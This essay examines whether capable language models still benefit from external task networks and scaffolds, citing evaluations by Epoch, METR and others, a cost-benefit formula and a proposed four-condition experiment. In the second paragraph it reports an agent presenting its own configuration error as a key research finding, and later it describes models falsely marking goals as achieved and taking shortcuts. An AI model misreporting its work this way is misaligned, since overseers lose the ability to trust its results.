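Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the first round, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. The November round included newer versions of both models, but none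 of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

A task network could prevent some of the models' mistakes. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A verifier that required every run to return an answer would have caught the failures before the agent wrote up the results.

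A task network would help less with other failures. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a chart with too much information. A network can include the task "make the chart clear", but checking the result would require the same judgement the model lacked. A method also cannot specify which finding matters in a study nobody has done before.

Two other tests found similar limits. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one human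 researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement.

So the first premise holds for fewer jobs than it did in 2024. Strong models still fail at long tasks, but more of the recorded failures are errors of judgement, which keeping steps in order doesn't prevent.

### What structure adds to a strong model

Testing the second premise requires running the same strong model with and without the structure. In the closest comparisons, controlling the order of steps had small effects. HTN-Orchestrate's explicit network added less than five points on either benchmark. In Schabert and Peters's trials, releasing steps one at a time slightly lowered the raw accuracy of the three larger models, though it eliminated shortcuts.

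Written expertise had larger effects in SkillsBench, although its creators had chosen tasks on which skills made a difference.

Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, found no clear benefit even from expertise. They reanalysed 180 runs by an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 15 cybersecurity exercises. The model and tools stayed the same, and only the written guidance changed:

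| Guidance | Length in tokens | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 77.8% |
| Lessons from earlier runs | 12,865 | 82.2% |
| Curated templates | 17,253 | 84.4% |
| Everything | 36,001 | 86.7% |

The pass rate rose with each addition, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.71 across the four conditions). The 95% confidence interval for the full set of guidance, compared with none, ranges from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, which includes both zero and SkillsBench's average gain of about 16 points. Any benefit was too small to detect in 180 runs, but the study can't rule one out. The agent also had limited room to improve, because it already passed more than three-quarters of its runs without guidance.

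Chacko and colleagues suggest that guidance adds little when tools give fast, exact feedback. An agent that learns within seconds that a step has failed can correct itself, so it has less need for instructions on avoiding the mistake. They cite an earlier version of SkillsBench, which found a gain of 4.5 points in software engineering, where tests and error messages are plentiful, and 51.9 points in healthcare. But these fields differ in many other ways, including how much a model already knows about them.

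They also propose testing this idea directly by replacing the tools' structured results with raw text. If the hypothesis is right, the same guidance should then help more. It would also mean that a task network's checks are most valuable where feedback is slow. Code that doesn't run produces an error at once, whereas a traveller may not discover until arrival that the hotel booking is for the wrong nights.

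### When the gain repays the cost

The third premise depends on how often someone will use the network. Let *g* be the increase in the success rate, *v* the value of each extra success, *c* the added running cost per job, *W* the cost of writing and testing the network, and *N* the number of jobs. The network pays for itself if:

*N* × (*g* × *v* − *c*) > *W*

Suppose a network costs $2,000 to write, following it adds 50 cents to each job, and each failure it prevents saves $25 of someone's time.

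| Success without the network | Success with it | Net saving per job | Jobs needed to recover $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | $9.50 | 211 |
| 90% | 93% | $0.25 | 8,000 |
| 95% | 97% | $0.00 | Never |

As models improve, the same network prevents fewer failures, so its value can disappear even if it still works. It can also start to do harm, for example by enforcing an order that stops a capable model from looking ahead. The developer has to spend part of *W* again whenever the tools or the model change, if only to find out which parts of the network are still useful.

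The result is different if failures are expensive. If each failure costs $5,000, perhaps because a payment goes to the wrong account, even raising the success rate from 95% to 97% saves almost $100 per job, and the network pays for itself in 21 jobs.

### Will models absorb their scaffolds?

Some researchers expect models to take over most of what scaffolds now do. Their reasoning resembles Rich Sutton's in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps for a while, but that general methods with more computing power eventually do better. His examples include chess and speech recognition.

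A library of hand-written methods is this kind of built-in knowledge. Some such knowledge has become unnecessary as models have improved. For example, strong models now find the blocks-world strategy for themselves, and Anthropic no longer needed the workaround for early stopping after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

However, the general methods Sutton favors are search and learning, and an HTN planner also searches. His argument therefore counts more against relying on hand-written knowledge than against running a planner outside the model. It is also about capability, and people may want a written procedure for other reasons.

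*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) argues for keeping procedural knowledge outside the model, because a model may know how to do a job but holds that knowledge in a form that nobody can inspect or edit. Its alternative is a Goal-Oriented Graph, which records goals and what each one requires. In the video game Minecraft, for example, making a diamond axe requires diamonds, which require an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots, and so on.

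The scaffold retrieves the part of the graph relevant to the current goal and adds it to the model's context. If a step fails, it can look up what the missing item requires and replan only that part. A developer can use the graph as advice, or have a program reject any action whose prerequisites aren't met. Unlike an HTN's methods, the graph doesn't have to be complete or correct. A language model built the Minecraft graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files.

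The graph greatly improved the agent's success rate in Minecraft. On the two hardest of seven levels, the agent with the graph succeeded 72.3% and 66.1% of the time using Llama 3.2-Vision, and 72.2% and 31.7% using Gemma 3. No alternative exceeded 11.5% on either level with either model. Both models are small by current standards, though, and the game's recipes have the kind of fixed prerequisites that the graph represents. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the idea in only one domain.

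Their claim that models remain unreliable planners also depends heavily on two studies from 2023, which the newer planning scores have superseded. But their argument for inspection doesn't depend on that claim. If an agent fails, a person can see from the graph which prerequisite was missing and correct that one entry, which they can't do with knowledge spread across a model's parameters.

If the model wrongly marks a goal as achieved, the trace still looks complete. Leung and colleagues call this the most dangerous way for such a system to fail while running, and recommend requiring evidence from the environment for important goals. In the hotel example, that evidence would be the booking system's confirmation rather than the model's statement that it had booked the room.

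### Reasons that may outlast better models

If a model can already keep steps in order and remember its progress over a week's worth of work, these are weak reasons to build a network for it. Supplying such a model with general know-how, such as booking the flights before the hotel, is also a weak reason. Better models are likely to weaken these reasons further.

However capable a model is, it can't know a company's private procedures, such as requiring a second signature on payments over $10,000, unless someone tells it. This is a reason to write the procedures down, but not necessarily to enforce them. A strong model may need only a clear document. In Schabert and Peters's trials, rewriting the procedure accounted for most of DeepSeek's improvement.

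Enforcement matters more when someone has to prove what happened, as a bank does with its sanctions checks. A stronger model is less likely to break a rule, but that doesn't prove it followed the rule. The bank may not need a whole task network, though, since a log of tool calls and one precondition on the approval action could be enough.

An external network may also save money by letting a small model do a job that otherwise needs a large one, as in two of ProcLLM's benchmarks. The saving shrinks as strong models get cheaper. It also depends on how much the scaffold requires of the small model, since the weakest models in Yu and colleagues' trials did worse with the scaffold than without it. For jobs that never vary, a planner can write out the tool calls itself, with hardly any model calls.

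### The experiment that would settle it

None of the existing HTN trials fully tests whether stronger models still need an external task network. ProcLLM ran a fixed procedure on older models, and ChatHTN's plans ran only in simulation. In HTN-Orchestrate, the model wrote the network itself. Jacopin and colleagues didn't test an agent on the job their planner handled.

A direct test would give one current frontier model the same jobs and tools in four conditions:

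- a basic agent loop
- the same loop with the whole procedure in the prompt
- a scaffold that releases the procedure in a fixed order, with a check after each task
- a full HTN, with alternative methods, preconditions and replanning after failures.

Comparing the first two conditions would show how much the written knowledge helps. The next pair would show what enforcement with checks adds, and the pair after that would show what choosing among methods adds. The jobs should include failing tools and impossible requests, because a full HTN differs most from a fixed list in those cases. The researchers should count rule violations and costs as well as correct answers.

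Such a test would need to be much larger than most so far. If the basic loop succeeds 80% of the time and a network raises this to 85%, reliably detecting the difference takes about 900 independent runs in each condition. ProcLLM's travel benchmark had 43 trips, which was enough only because the unaided models almost always failed.
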